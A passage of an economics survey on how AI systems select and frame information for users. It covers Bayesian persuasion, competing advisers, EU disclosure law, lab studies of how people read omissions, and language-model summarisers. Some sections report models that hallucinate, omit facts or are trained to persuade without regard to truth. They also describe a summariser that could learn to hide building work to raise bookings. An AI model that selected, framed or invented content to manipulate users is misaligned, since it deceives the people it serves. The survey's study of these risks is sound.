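The main example is a doctor who consults systems run by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each system's payoff is the doctor's payoff, which reflects the patient's health, plus a bonus of 0.2 if she prescribes its company's drug. If she has to prescribe one of the two drugs, the average of the systems' payoffs is her payoff plus 0.1, whichever she chooses, so the biases cancel out and ε is zero.

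Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user then gets at least what a system with her own goals would give her, minus 2ε. The theorem applies if each system could, by itself, tell her enough to find her best action. To see why it holds when ε is zero, suppose she gets less than this in some equilibrium. If any one of the systems told her everything, her payoff would rise, and so would the weighted average of the systems' payoffs. At least one system would therefore gain by telling her everything, so this was not an equilibrium.

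The argument fails when all the systems want the same thing and the user doesn't. If the doctor may also prescribe no drug, both companies prefer some prescription to none. With equal weights, ε is then 0.05, so she could lose up to 0.1. Booking sites are a more extreme case. A traveller's payoff is 1 if the hotel is good and 0 if it is poor, but a site earns the same commission for both. The closest weighted average of the sites' payoffs is still 0.5 away from hers, so ε is 0.5, and subtracting 2ε from her maximum payoff of 1 leaves a guarantee of zero. Competition for her business might still help her, but this theorem doesn't show it.

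The systems also have to respond to each other. In a second example from the paper, rescaled here to 90 defendants, 60 are guilty and 30 are innocent. A judge gets 2 for each right verdict and 1 for each wrong one. A prosecutor gains only from convictions and a defence lawyer only from acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. Suppose the prosecutor and the lawyer each plan as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because without more information the judge would convict everyone. The lawyer presents all 30 innocent defendants and 30 of the guilty ones as innocent, and the judge acquits these 60. She is right 60 times in 90, no better than if she had convicted everyone. A prosecutor who took the lawyer's policy into account would expose the 30 guilty defendants.

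Each system in this model commits to its policy, and the user knows all the policies before she starts. Competition among the systems means she doesn't have to trust their goals, but she still needs some reason to believe that they will keep to their policies.

The evidence for the condition on goals is also indirect. Collina and colleagues had a language model rate films and ethical scenarios under up to 100 different prompts. The best weighted combination of its ratings matched a target set much better than the ratings from any single prompt did. But they measured the average squared error, while ε in the theorem is the largest error for any action and state. Different prompts are also a weak stand-in for companies with money at stake. In simulated markets with up to six systems, the user did at least as well as the theory predicts, and adding a second system usually raised her payoff significantly.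 *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users with different goals, under a condition that can describe providers who care how many users take a particular action.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) doesn't assume commitment. In its model, a user compares the answers of two AI systems. One is fully informed and the other has no information, but the user doesn't know which is which. Each system's only goal is to be picked, and the user's goal is to pick the informed one.

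Suppose the true answer is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and her own estimate is never off by more than 25. In her best equilibrium, the informed system tells the truth and the other gives a random number. In 58 per cent of cases, only one answer is within 25 of her estimate, so she knows which system is informed. In the other 42 per cent, both answers are plausible, and she picks the right system half the time. She is therefore right in 79 per cent of cases. If her estimate could be off by as much as 50, this would fall to 67 per cent.

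The equilibrium depends on what she does when both answers are plausible. If she tossed a coin, the uninformed system would give answers near 50, because these are more often close to her estimate. She can remove this incentive by favouring the more extreme answer. For example, she can pick it with a probability that rises from one half in the middle of the scale to five sixths at the ends. This doesn't reduce her chance of picking the true answer, because two plausible answers are equally likely to be true when the uninformed system guesses at random. Under this rule, the informed system does best by telling the truth. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she couldn't improve her chances by committing to a rule in advance or by making the systems debate for longer.

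Other equilibria exist, including one in which both systems send meaningless answers and she picks at random. The model also assumes that exactly one system is informed, and that neither has a stake in what she does after picking it. If two booking sites both knew about the builders and both earned a commission, they could show her the same page without a warning, and she would learn nothing by comparing them.

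### Whom to bind, and how tightly

If nobody can verify a system's goals, it may be safer to limit what it can do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares her goals but lets it decide which patients to treat. She can count the treatments but can't check the AI's reasoning in each case. She therefore fixes the share of each patient group that it treats, and limits how much its data can reveal about who will benefit.

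Suppose that a treatment would benefit 40 of 100 patients and harm the other 60. Each treated patient adds 1 to the score if helped and subtracts 1 if harmed. With unlimited data and a quota of 40, an AI that shares the designer's goals treats the 40 who would benefit and scores 40. An AI with opposite goals fills the same quota with patients the treatment would harm and scores −40. The quota doesn't prevent this, just as a count of passes didn't prevent the dealer from swapping her cars.

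Now suppose the data can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but cannot show that anyone's chance of benefiting is below 30 per cent. In the best case, one patient in seven is certain to benefit and the rest have a 30 per cent chance. A quota of about 14 gives a best score of about 14. In the worst case, the AI treats 14 people with a 30 per cent chance each, for an average score of about −6. A designer who gives losses twice the weight of gains would reject the AI if its data were unlimited, but accept it under this restriction.

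Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best restrictions are one-sided. When a treatment is unlikely to help a group, the designer should never limit evidence that it will help someone, but may limit evidence that it will cause harm. When it is likely to help, the reverse is true. Building such a restriction may be the hard part in practice. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can find or construct data with any limits she likes, even though she doesn't know how the data relate to the outcome.

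The chooser could also bind part of her own decision-making. In *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev 2026), a fixed rule decides some cases and a human decides the others as she thinks best. The informed party, who is in the system's position, wants a higher decision whatever the truth. If the rule decides every case, he can send meaningless messages, so full commitment can't guarantee the chooser more than she would get without any messages.

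For example, suppose a lender wants to lend 1 to good borrowers and 0 to bad ones, and the rule and the human each decide half of the cases. The rule lends 0 after the message "low" and 1 after "high". Borrowers will use both messages only if they lead to the same average loan:

½ × 0 + ½ × a(low) = ½ × 1 + ½ × a(high),

where a(low) and a(high) are the human's loans after each message. The human must therefore lend 1 after "low" and 0 after "high", which makes sense only if all the good borrowers say "low" and all the bad ones say "high". The messages reveal everything, although in reverse.

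In this example the rule always decides wrongly and the human makes no mistakes. Iakovlev's best mechanism leaves most cases to a rule designed for the messages it will receive, and the few human decisions keep those messages informative. If there are only two kinds of borrower, the mechanism guarantees the lender as much as any mechanism could give her in its best equilibrium.

That guarantee has a large exception, which is the case where all borrowers send the same message. Iakovlev assumes this doesn't happen, but none of his mechanisms can rule it out. The human also has to decide the right share of cases. If the human decided more than half of the cases in the example, "low" would bring larger loans than "high", and the borrowers would no longer reveal everything.

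### What European law requires

Some of these constraints are already legal duties in the European Union. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms to set out, "in plain and intelligible language, the main parameters used in their recommender systems". Platforms must include "the criteria which are most significant in determining the information suggested" and explain the relative importance of the parameters. Small companies are generally exempt. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and, if regulators ask, explain how their recommender systems work.

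The main parameters cover much less than a full summary policy. A site could state that it favours popular amenities without telling travellers that it never mentions building work. Article 27 also applies more clearly to the order of search results than to the choice of three facts about one hotel.

EU consumer law covers the omission itself. Under Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a commercial practice is misleading if it "omits material information that the average consumer needs" for an informed decision and is therefore likely to lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is close to the standard of completeness, which the page without the builders failed. The directive also takes account of limited space and any steps the trader took to provide the information by other means, so a link to the full record could help the site's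 defence.

A 2019 amendment also requires sites that let consumers search different traders' offers to treat "the main parameters determining the ranking of products" as material information. The traveller can therefore challenge some omissions even if the site never promised her anything. But the usual legal test is whether the missing information would have changed the average consumer's decision. This test gives less protection to someone with unusual needs, and its result depends on how people read such pages.

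## How do people respond to selected facts and AI summaries?

Whether a page that omits the builders misleads an average consumer depends on what she infers from the omission. Economists have used laboratory games, where the experimenter knows exactly what each player can't see, to test whether people are closer to the sophisticated traveller or the naive one. Research on AI summaries is newer, and most of it measures how much a summary influences people rather than what they infer from its omissions.

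### Do people treat silence as bad news?

The unravelling argument works only if receivers treat a sender's silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback.

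A little leniency is enough to stop the unravelling, as the example of the inspector's scores from 0 to 10 shows. Suppose travellers take a missing score to mean 2.5 instead of 0. The site then prints every score of 3 or more and hides the 0s, 1s and 2s, which average 1. Travellers overrate these hotels by 1.5 points on average, and the site has no reason to disclose more until they lower that guess. They would do so only after getting feedback on the true scores of enough hotels without a printed one.

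In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied how far senders could commit and whether their messages were verifiable. The theory predicts that commitment should make senders reveal less when messages are verifiable and more when they are not. Fréchette and colleagues point out that verifiability should make no difference under full commitment, which is why the site in the one-hotel example got 60 bookings with or without proof.

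The participants reacted to commitment in the predicted directions, but not always by the predicted amounts. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* attributes part of the difference to "commitment blindness" in some senders, who behaved somewhat as if they had no power to commit. They revealed too much when information was verifiable and too little when it wasn't. These senders were people playing the system's role in a laboratory, and a booking site that tests its pages on millions of visitors may well avoid their mistake.

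### Numbers that never appear on the screen

People can neglect missing information even when no sender has a motive for withholding it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had participants in a Bonn laboratory estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her all the other numbers on the same side of 100 as her guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

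In one of the eight tasks, participants who guessed "high" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Each of the two missing numbers had to be 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6 = 110. The four visible numbers average 130. The mean answer among the 74 people in the main treatment was about 119. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and their mean answer was 110.

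Enke describes each answer b as a mixture,

b = (1 − χ) × (correct estimate) + χ × (average of the visible numbers) + random error,

where χ is 0 for someone who corrects fully for the missing numbers and 1 for someone who ignores them. Over all eight tasks, hiding the numbers raised χ by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method. It also lowered participants' expected earnings from the tasks from €10.32 to €6.33.

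Few people correct halfway for the missing numbers, so the average is misleading about individuals. Only about half of the participants followed a rule stable enough to identify, but 87 per cent of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely. Of the 224 people in the main treatment and two variants of it, roughly a third were close to rational and 51 almost completely ignored the missing numbers.

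The results also help decide which model of a naive chooser is more realistic. In the task above, Guo and Spiess's naive chooser would count each missing number as 100, the general average, and answer 120, while Nair and colleagues' would answer 130. The mean answer of 119 is close to the first answer, but it could equally come from a mixture of people who answered 110 and 130. Enke therefore ran another treatment in which participants saw four numbers picked at random and knew that there were four more. If the visible numbers averaged 130, someone who counted each missing number as 100 would estimate 115. A large majority of those who weren't rational averaged only the numbers they saw, so they were closer to Nair and colleagues' chooser.

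Enke's explanation is that participants don't think of the missing numbers. An on-screen reminder to think about them cut neglect by about half, which suggests that the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Neglect was greater when the task was more complex. In one treatment, every number was either 70 or 130. In another, the low numbers were all 70, but the high ones took six different values from 104 to 150. In both treatments, participants who had guessed "high" knew that any missing number was 70, so the correction was equally easy. Yet neglect was substantially greater with the more varied numbers, even though participants spent longer on them. Neglect fell when participants had only two numbers to average instead of six.

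Another 75 participants first did six practice tasks, with feedback on the true average and what they would have earned, but they neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else. This seems to conflict with the role of feedback in Jin and colleagues' game, but six tasks is not many. The true average also doesn't show people why they were wrong, whereas someone who learns what a silent sender was hiding can immediately see that silence was a bad sign.

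Every participant had passed a test on the rule, so people can know how a selection works and still not use that knowledge when they read what was selected. This is also discouraging for laws that rely on disclosing a ranking's main parameters.

The same error occurs when the selection comes from other people's choices. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of it in an investment game where people could learn from others' outcomes. The error was more severe when the others were more sophisticated, probably because sophisticated investors avoid bad projects, so the outcomes people see are better than those of a typical project. Hotel reviews are selected in a similar way, because only people who chose a hotel can review it.

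### AI summaries of products

*First Impressions* reports an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and 278 American participants recruited online. Participants considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they first saw Amazon's description, then either an AI summary or four user reviews, and then the other. After each stage, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

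On average, the summary moved participants' opinion of the product by 0.64 points in the summary's direction and their intention to buy by 0.61. The effect varied greatly with the summary's tone and its place in the order. The following figures come from the study's regression coefficients and apply to someone whose previous rating was average.

| Summary | Opinion, summary before reviews | Opinion, summary after reviews | Intention to buy, summary before reviews | Intention to buy, summary after reviews |
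|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The scale may explain part of the gap between the two rows. People who have just read a seller's description probably start above the midpoint, so they have more room to move down than up.

The authors interpret the effect of order as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first thing one learns. But reviews were about equally influential in either position, and only the summary lost influence by coming second. When the two sources disagreed, the reviews' influence on opinions rose by 0.67 points and the summary's by only 0.08. A traveller who reads the reviews after a misleading summary can therefore largely correct the impression it left. The experiment can't measure how many travellers would choose to read the reviews, because it showed them to everyone.

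Participants often failed to notice how much the summary had influenced them. In about 28 per cent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5 per cent of cases. Warnings that AI is unreliable may therefore do little good, because these readers already claimed to discount it.

These results show how summaries influence people, but not how truthful selection does, because the researchers altered the summaries by hand. A real Amazon summary praised the camera's fast autofocus and long battery life, and the negative version called the autofocus slow and the battery life lacking. Keeping the topics and sentence structure the same is good experimental practice, but a truthful system couldn't have written both versions. Real summaries also tend to be more measured than these.

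The reviews are closer to the subject. They were genuine, and the researchers showed people either four reviews with four or five stars or four with one or two. People's ratings moved towards whichever set they saw. When the reviews agreed with the summary, participants said they had enough information in nine in ten answers, compared with eight in ten when the two conflicted. People noticed missing information more often when something on the screen pointed to it, which fits Enke's explanation.

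In a smaller study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Abeer Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either product reviews or language models' summaries of them. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, those who read summaries of positive reviews said they would buy the product 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.3 per cent for those who read the original reviews.

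This gap of 31 percentage points may differ from the small effect of positive summaries in *First Impressions* because the studies make different comparisons. One adds a summary to what people have already read, and the other replaces the reviews with a summary. A favourable review usually contains a few reservations, and a summary that drops them could make the product look better than the review did. With 70 readers, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

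The models changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5 per cent of cases. Live Science also reports that they hallucinated, or made false statements, 60 per cent of the time when asked questions. That figure doesn't measure how many summaries contained invented facts.

### Leaving out the ending, and leaving out a score

*Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* compared two kinds of AI summary in a randomised field experiment on a video-sharing platform. One kind recapped the facts of a video, and the other withheld key details to create suspense. The recaps reduced viewing of both science videos and videos on the humanities and history, apparently because some people got what they wanted from the summary. The suspenseful summaries increased viewing of the humanities and history videos but reduced viewing of the science videos, whose audience was looking for information.

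The platform could therefore gain from omitting facts in one genre and lose from it in the other. The science result shows that people sometimes turn away when a summary leaves out what they came for. These viewers may have been sceptical in the way the unravelling argument requires, or they may just have been annoyed. View counts also don't measure whether people were glad they watched.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, studied omission in a simulated market for AI systems. In each of ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten systems. A system's quality depended on its accuracy score and a data score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. The experiment varied the share of low-quality systems across three levels. At each level, some participants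 saw no scores and others saw only the accuracy score. At the highest level, another group saw both scores.

Without scores, participants delegated too little when low-quality systems were rare and too much when they were common, and experience improved their choices only slightly. The accuracy score alone helped them avoid enough low-quality systems to offset a doubling in the number of such systems, although it helped less as those systems became more common. The score improved people's decisions about when to delegate without making them delegate more often.

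Under full disclosure, participants saw both scores and avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58 per cent of their predictions, even though the systems they chose were right 90 per cent of the time. As a result, they earned about 20 per cent less than they could have by always delegating. On average, they did no better than participants who saw only the accuracy score in a market with few bad systems.

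Participants in this market could infer nothing about a system from its lack of a data score, because the experimenters withheld that score for every system. The experiment therefore shows that people can make good use of an incomplete label when a fixed rule determines what it omits. It doesn't test whether they would have become suspicious of a seller who published only its better score.

### Measuring the response before choosing the policy

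To allow for all these habits, a designer would normally need a theory of how people reason. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) avoid needing one in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by measuring how often people are right and calculating the best policy from that.

Their AI estimates the probability x that a statement is true. The estimates are calibrated, so 70 per cent of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. If people ignore the AI or stop looking things up because of it, the effect is already included in V. The designer can also let the AI decide alone, in which case it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best achievable accuracy at x is then

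W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

The designer can also give a vaguer report that covers several estimates, as long as it equals their average. The designer then chooses reports to maximise the average of W. This is Kamenica and Gentzkow's method, with accuracy in place of the site's earnings and the added limit that the AI can't reveal more than it knows. If V is convex, people should see the exact estimate for every statement they decide.

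Suppose the AI rates 40 of 100 statements at 0.95, 20 at 0.5 and 40 at 0.05. In a trial, people are right 85 per cent of the time when they see 0.95 or 0.05, and 70 per cent of the time when they see 0.5. From these figures, the designer can calculate how each policy would perform without testing it.

| Policy | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People decide and see no estimates | 70 |
| People decide and see the estimates | 82 |
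| The AI decides everything | 86 |
| The AI decides the 80 confident cases, people the other 20 | 90 |

The first row follows from the trial because people who see no estimates know only the average, 0.5. In the last row, seeing the AI's estimate for their 20 cases makes no difference, since an estimate of 0.5 adds nothing to what people already know.

With a different curve, withholding information can be better. Suppose people are right 75 per cent of the time when they see 0.5, because they search carefully, but only 68 per cent when they see 0.3 or 0.7, because they search less. If equal numbers of statements have ratings of 0.3 and 0.7, the designer can report 0.5 for all of them. People should then be right 75 per cent of the time, which is also better than the AI's 70 per cent.

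Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. They recruited a sample designed to be representative of American adults and paid participants 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance to win 20 dollars. In the first stage, each participant saw the AI's estimate for 30 statements and could search the web before answering. The researchers estimated V from the answers and used it to predict the results of five policies. In the second stage, new participants classified eight statements under each policy.

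The curve was roughly convex. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. The best policy therefore had the same form as in the last row of the table: the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its estimates. Hiding the estimates in those cases made no detectable difference. When people had to make every decision, they did best seeing the exact estimates, but three levels ("likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true") worked about as well. Seeing no estimates was significantly worse. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

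People gave too much weight to what they had found or believed themselves, but they did not underestimate the AI. Errors in combining their own information with the AI's accounted for at least 7.7 per cent of their wrong answers. They also put in less effort when they saw a confident estimate, but this affected accuracy only slightly.

The curve may have a different shape in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which a less precise AI led to better decisions because people paid more attention. In another, by Dreyfuss and Hoong, the AI had all the information the humans had, and a simple recommendation worked better than full disclosure.

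The method assumes that V stays the same when the policy changes, so a report of 0.5 must lead to the same accuracy whether the AI's own estimate is 0.5 or the designer has combined cases it rated at 0.3 and 0.7. This can fail if people and the AI rely on the same evidence. In an extreme case, a person who has exactly the same evidence as the AI can only guess when its estimate really is 0.5, but is always right when "0.5" covers some statements that are certainly true and others that are certainly false. The fact-checking data contained a few violations of the assumption, but the predictions were still accurate.

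This would be much harder to apply to a page of selected facts. The participants always saw a calibrated probability, whereas travellers reading a hotel page have to infer the probability themselves. Suppose that, under a site's policy, "rooftop pool" and "no road noise" each mean a 60 per cent chance that the hotel is good. A sophisticated traveller responds to both in the same way. A naive one may be impressed by the pool but not by the lack of road noise, so her accuracy depends on the words as well as the probability, and no single curve V describes her.

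### A population of both kinds

People come closest to the sophisticated model when someone else has done the inference, as with a calibrated estimate or a score that follows a fixed rule, though even then they rely too much on their own judgement. They are closest to the naive model when they have to think of what is missing, particularly if the visible material is complicated. They probably do worse with an ordinary hotel page than with Enke's screen, because the page's facts are more varied, nobody has explained the policy, and travellers get no feedback on the hotels they pass over.

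A site therefore faces a mixture of the two types. In the three-hotel example, when 50 poor hotels have a pool, a site that cannot commit gets no bookings per 100 hotels if travellers are sophisticated and 80 if they are naive. If a quarter of travellers are naive, the site averages 20. The site can still mislead the naive minority when the majority is suspicious, because it loses no bookings by ignoring people who won't book anyway.

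If the site can commit to showing the pool at only 60 hotels, both types book all 60. The naive travellers are then right 70 times in 100 instead of 50. The site prefers this policy if fewer than three quarters of its customers are naive, since 80 × 3/4 = 60. In Enke's experiment, about two thirds of participants were not close to rational, and many of them still partly corrected. With similar customers, a site that could commit would do so, and naive travellers would benefit from sharing the site with sophisticated ones.

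## Do language-model summarisers fit the models?

Once a booking site has settled on a policy, it can now have a language model write its pages. The game-theoretic models assume that every fact on a page comes from the hotel's record, that wording makes no difference, and that the system picks facts to serve a goal. They also take the record as given, although people with a stake in the summary may have written parts of it.

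### Are the stated facts true?

In Nair and colleagues' model, a page is a subset of the hotel's attributes, so a false fact can't appear. A language model that writes freely isn't limited to the record. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), which deals with medical notes, distinguishes *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which add something the source doesn't contain. If the record gives a pool that closes in October, "open all year" is an intrinsic hallucination and "popular with families" is an extrinsic one. The pool may be popular with families, but nobody can tell from the record. According to the paper, newer models tend to write plausible statements that can't be verified rather than outright fabrications.

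*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) measured such errors in answers to questions about a set of documents. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination.

| Tool | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in those answers | Hallucinations per answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 of 15 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 4 of 10 | 4 | 1.6 |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 | 3 | 0.4 |

The paper attributes NotebookLM's lower error rate to its explicit citations, but the samples are small. If ChatGPT and NotebookLM were equally reliable, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The tools have also changed since 2025, so the figures are a better guide to the kind of error to expect than to current rates.

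A citation helps a reader check a sentence, but the sentence may still misstate the passage it cites. A site can prevent this, as Guo and Spiess propose, by letting the model select facts but not write any text. For example, the model can return only the ID numbers of the facts it selects, and ordinary software can copy those facts from the record onto the page.

This method guarantees only accurate copying. The record may be out of date, and a passage can mislead when copied out of context. For example, a page might copy "very quiet" from a review that says "very quiet until the bar opens". The site therefore has to store facts as statements that are true on their own.

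When the model rewrites freely, even a low error rate can be dangerous if the site can choose among drafts. In the example, the 40 good hotels are quiet and have a pool, while the 60 poor ones have a bar and are either quiet or have a pool, but not both. The traveller books when a page mentions both quiet and a pool. If the model falsely adds the missing attraction at one poor hotel in ten, she books 6 poor hotels and makes the right decision for 94 of the 100 hotels.

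Suppose the site generates ten drafts for each hotel and publishes the one most likely to get a booking. If the errors are independent, 65 per cent of the poor hotels will have at least one draft with the false fact. She books 39 of the poor hotels and is right 61 times in 100, hardly better than if she had booked nothing.

### What do the summaries leave out?

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes *hallucination bias*, where a summary misrepresents what someone said, from *inclusion bias*, where it leaves some people out. Models don't attend equally to all parts of a long text, so a summary may under-represent a speaker because of when she spoke in the debate. The paper also cites a study in which older, smaller models favoured left-of-centre opinions when they summarised social media posts.

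A language model's summary of a hotel page could leave out the building work next door because it was fact 150 of 200. The site would benefit from this omission, but no one would have planned it.

Other errors work against the seller. The study with 70 readers, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, also found that most of the models it tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo, changed the tone of their sources in 14.5 to 16 per cent of cases. The small model Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5 per cent. For Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which a site that earns commission on sales is unlikely to want. These models are old, and the tone figures don't show how often a summary leaves out a decisive fact.

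Accidental omissions make silence harder to interpret. In the example of the inspector's scores from 0 to 10, the site had to print every score above 0 because the traveller took a missing score as bad news. Suppose the site's language model also drops one score in five by accident, whatever the score is. Missing scores then average about 2.9, even if the site deliberately hides every 0, 1 and 2, so the site does better by hiding those scores than by printing them.

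Omissions are also hard for other models to catch. *MABPD* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents debate whether a news article is biased. In its analysis of failures, omission accounted for 46 per cent, biased selection of sources for 32 per cent and subtle framing for 22 per cent. A model can spot a loaded word in the article, but to notice a missing fact it has to know that fact from somewhere else. A checker with the hotel's full record would have that information, but it would still have to decide which of the 197 facts missing from a page would have changed the traveller's mind.

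### When the wording changes and the facts do not

Most of the models treat "rooftop pool" and "a pool on the roof" as the same message. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds wording to Bayesian persuasion. It defines a *framing* as a message the system chooses before it observes what the item is like, such as a slogan that appears on every page. Wording that varied with a hotel's quality would be part of the signal, and a traveller who knew the policy could interpret that wording like a badge.

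A framing c replaces the chooser's prior μ₀ with a subjective prior, μ_c. The system can choose the framing but not its effect, which depends on the chooser and her culture and need not follow Bayes' rule. When she then sees the signal, she updates from μ_c by Bayes' rule.

The true prior μ₀ still determines how many hotels of each kind there are. Suppose that 30 hotels in 100 are good, but the slogan "Chosen by people who love to travel" leads the traveller to expect 40. The site can now give the badge to two thirds of the poor hotels instead of three sevenths, because

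0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5.

She books about 77 hotels instead of 60, and only 39 per cent of them are good. She is right 53 times in 100, but would have been right 70 times if she had never booked. The slogan causes this even though it contains no false statement about any hotel. A badge alone can't make a sophisticated traveller with an accurate prior do worse than never booking, because she could always ignore it.

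A tiny change in belief can have a large effect if the badge policy is fixed. Suppose that 33 hotels in 100 are good and the site gives the badge to all of them and to half of the poor ones. The traveller's posterior is 49.6 per cent, so she books nothing. If a slogan raises her prior from 33 per cent to one third, her posterior reaches 50 per cent and she books every hotel with a badge, about 66 in 100. This follows an example about a prosecutor in the paper. (The printed version swaps the policies for guilty and innocent defendants, but its numbers fit this one.)

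Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps occur for almost all payoffs when the policy has a signal that every kind of item can produce. They also prove that finding the best framing for a fixed policy is NP-hard, even if the system can induce any belief. If the system can choose the policy and the framing together, its best payoff changes smoothly with the chooser's belief, because it can adjust the policy to fit. This joint problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time when the system can induce any belief and its payoff depends only on what the chooser does, as it does for a site on a fixed commission.

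To apply this, the system has to predict how people will react to a text, and Dütting and colleagues use a language model for the prediction. Their test case is an invented outdoor clothing brand that wants to attract people who care mainly about looks. The slogan and product description are the framing, and discounts are the signal, since buyers can learn which products tend to have them.

One language model writes the framing, another estimates what the target buyers would believe after reading it, and a third scores how sound it is, from 0 to 1. A linear program then computes the best discount policy for those beliefs. The writing model receives the brand's payoff multiplied by the soundness score, along with the reasons for the estimates, and writes a new framing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both improved on the real Patagonia text they started from, Claude by a larger margin.

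In this scheme, soundness affects the score but isn't a requirement. A slogan with a soundness of 0.9 scores higher than a perfectly sound one if it raises the brand's payoff by more than about 11 per cent. A truthful system would have to reject the unsound slogan however much it raised the payoff.

"Strategic Information Design with Truthful Summaries" checked the predicted beliefs with 55 people recruited online. They read the Patagonia text and chose, from pairs of product types, the one that a target buyer would think more typical of the brand. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the beliefs inferred from their answers. Claude's were further off but ranked the product types in the same order. This is encouraging for one text, but GPT-5.2 also estimated the effect of all the later texts, which no buyers saw. A writing model that tries many slogans may find some whose effect on people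 GPT-5.2 overestimates.

### Do models select strategically?

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested whether language models can change opinions on disputed claims from four collections of human arguments and debates. In conversations of one or three rounds, one model tried to win support for a claim, and another rated its own support from 1 to 7. The listener was always a model, and in the main test of 475 cases it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

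| Persuader | Average gain in one round | Average gain in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

They then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 cases, rewarding it for shifting the other model's rating. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also did better against two models that were not used in its training.

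The only human participants were 45 judges, who read 149 transcripts and assessed the persuaded model's decisions. Cheng and You conclude that the model's changes of opinion were mostly reasonable in direction and size. This gives some support for using a model as a stand-in for people, but it doesn't show that the same messages would have persuaded the judges.

The gains also depend heavily on which model is being persuaded. In one round, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points from Llama and 1.48 from Mistral-7B. The small model gained 1.21 from Mistral even before training, so changing the listener made much more difference than using a stronger persuader.

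Another result only partly fits the theory. Bayesian persuasion predicts that gains are largest when the chooser starts undecided and smaller when she is already opposed or convinced. In these tests, gains were generally larger when the persuaded model's initial confidence in the claim was medium or high.

It is also unclear how much of this was selection. The strongest persuaders varied their messages more from round to round, which Cheng and You interpret as adaptive disclosure, but a model can vary its wording without changing what it discloses. The persuader wrote freely instead of choosing from a fixed record, and its reward depended only on the change in rating, so an invented statistic would have been rewarded as much as a true one with the same effect.

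The training does show that a model can become more persuasive without anyone telling it how. If a booking site trained its summariser to increase bookings, the model could learn to leave out building work even though no instruction mentioned it.

### A persuader that describes its own policy

Bayesian persuasion also requires the chooser to know the policy. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the persuader describes it during the conversation. For example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80 per cent chance the seller is lying.

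The buyer is supposed to treat this as the policy. If 30 per cent of the cars are good and an honest or dishonest seller always praises a good one, praise raises her belief to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.35,

which isn't enough for her to buy. The method therefore chooses the stated probabilities to make acceptance just worthwhile. Here the seller would admit to lying about 43 per cent of bad cars, or three sevenths, the same share of poor hotels to which the booking site gave its badge.

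Nothing enforces this statement, so it has the same weakness as a booking site's unchecked promise about its badges. A seller who praises every bad car can quote the same 43 per cent, so a sophisticated buyer's belief stays at 30 per cent unless outside evidence, such as a record of past sales, supports the number. A naive buyer might still benefit, because she would otherwise have believed the praise.

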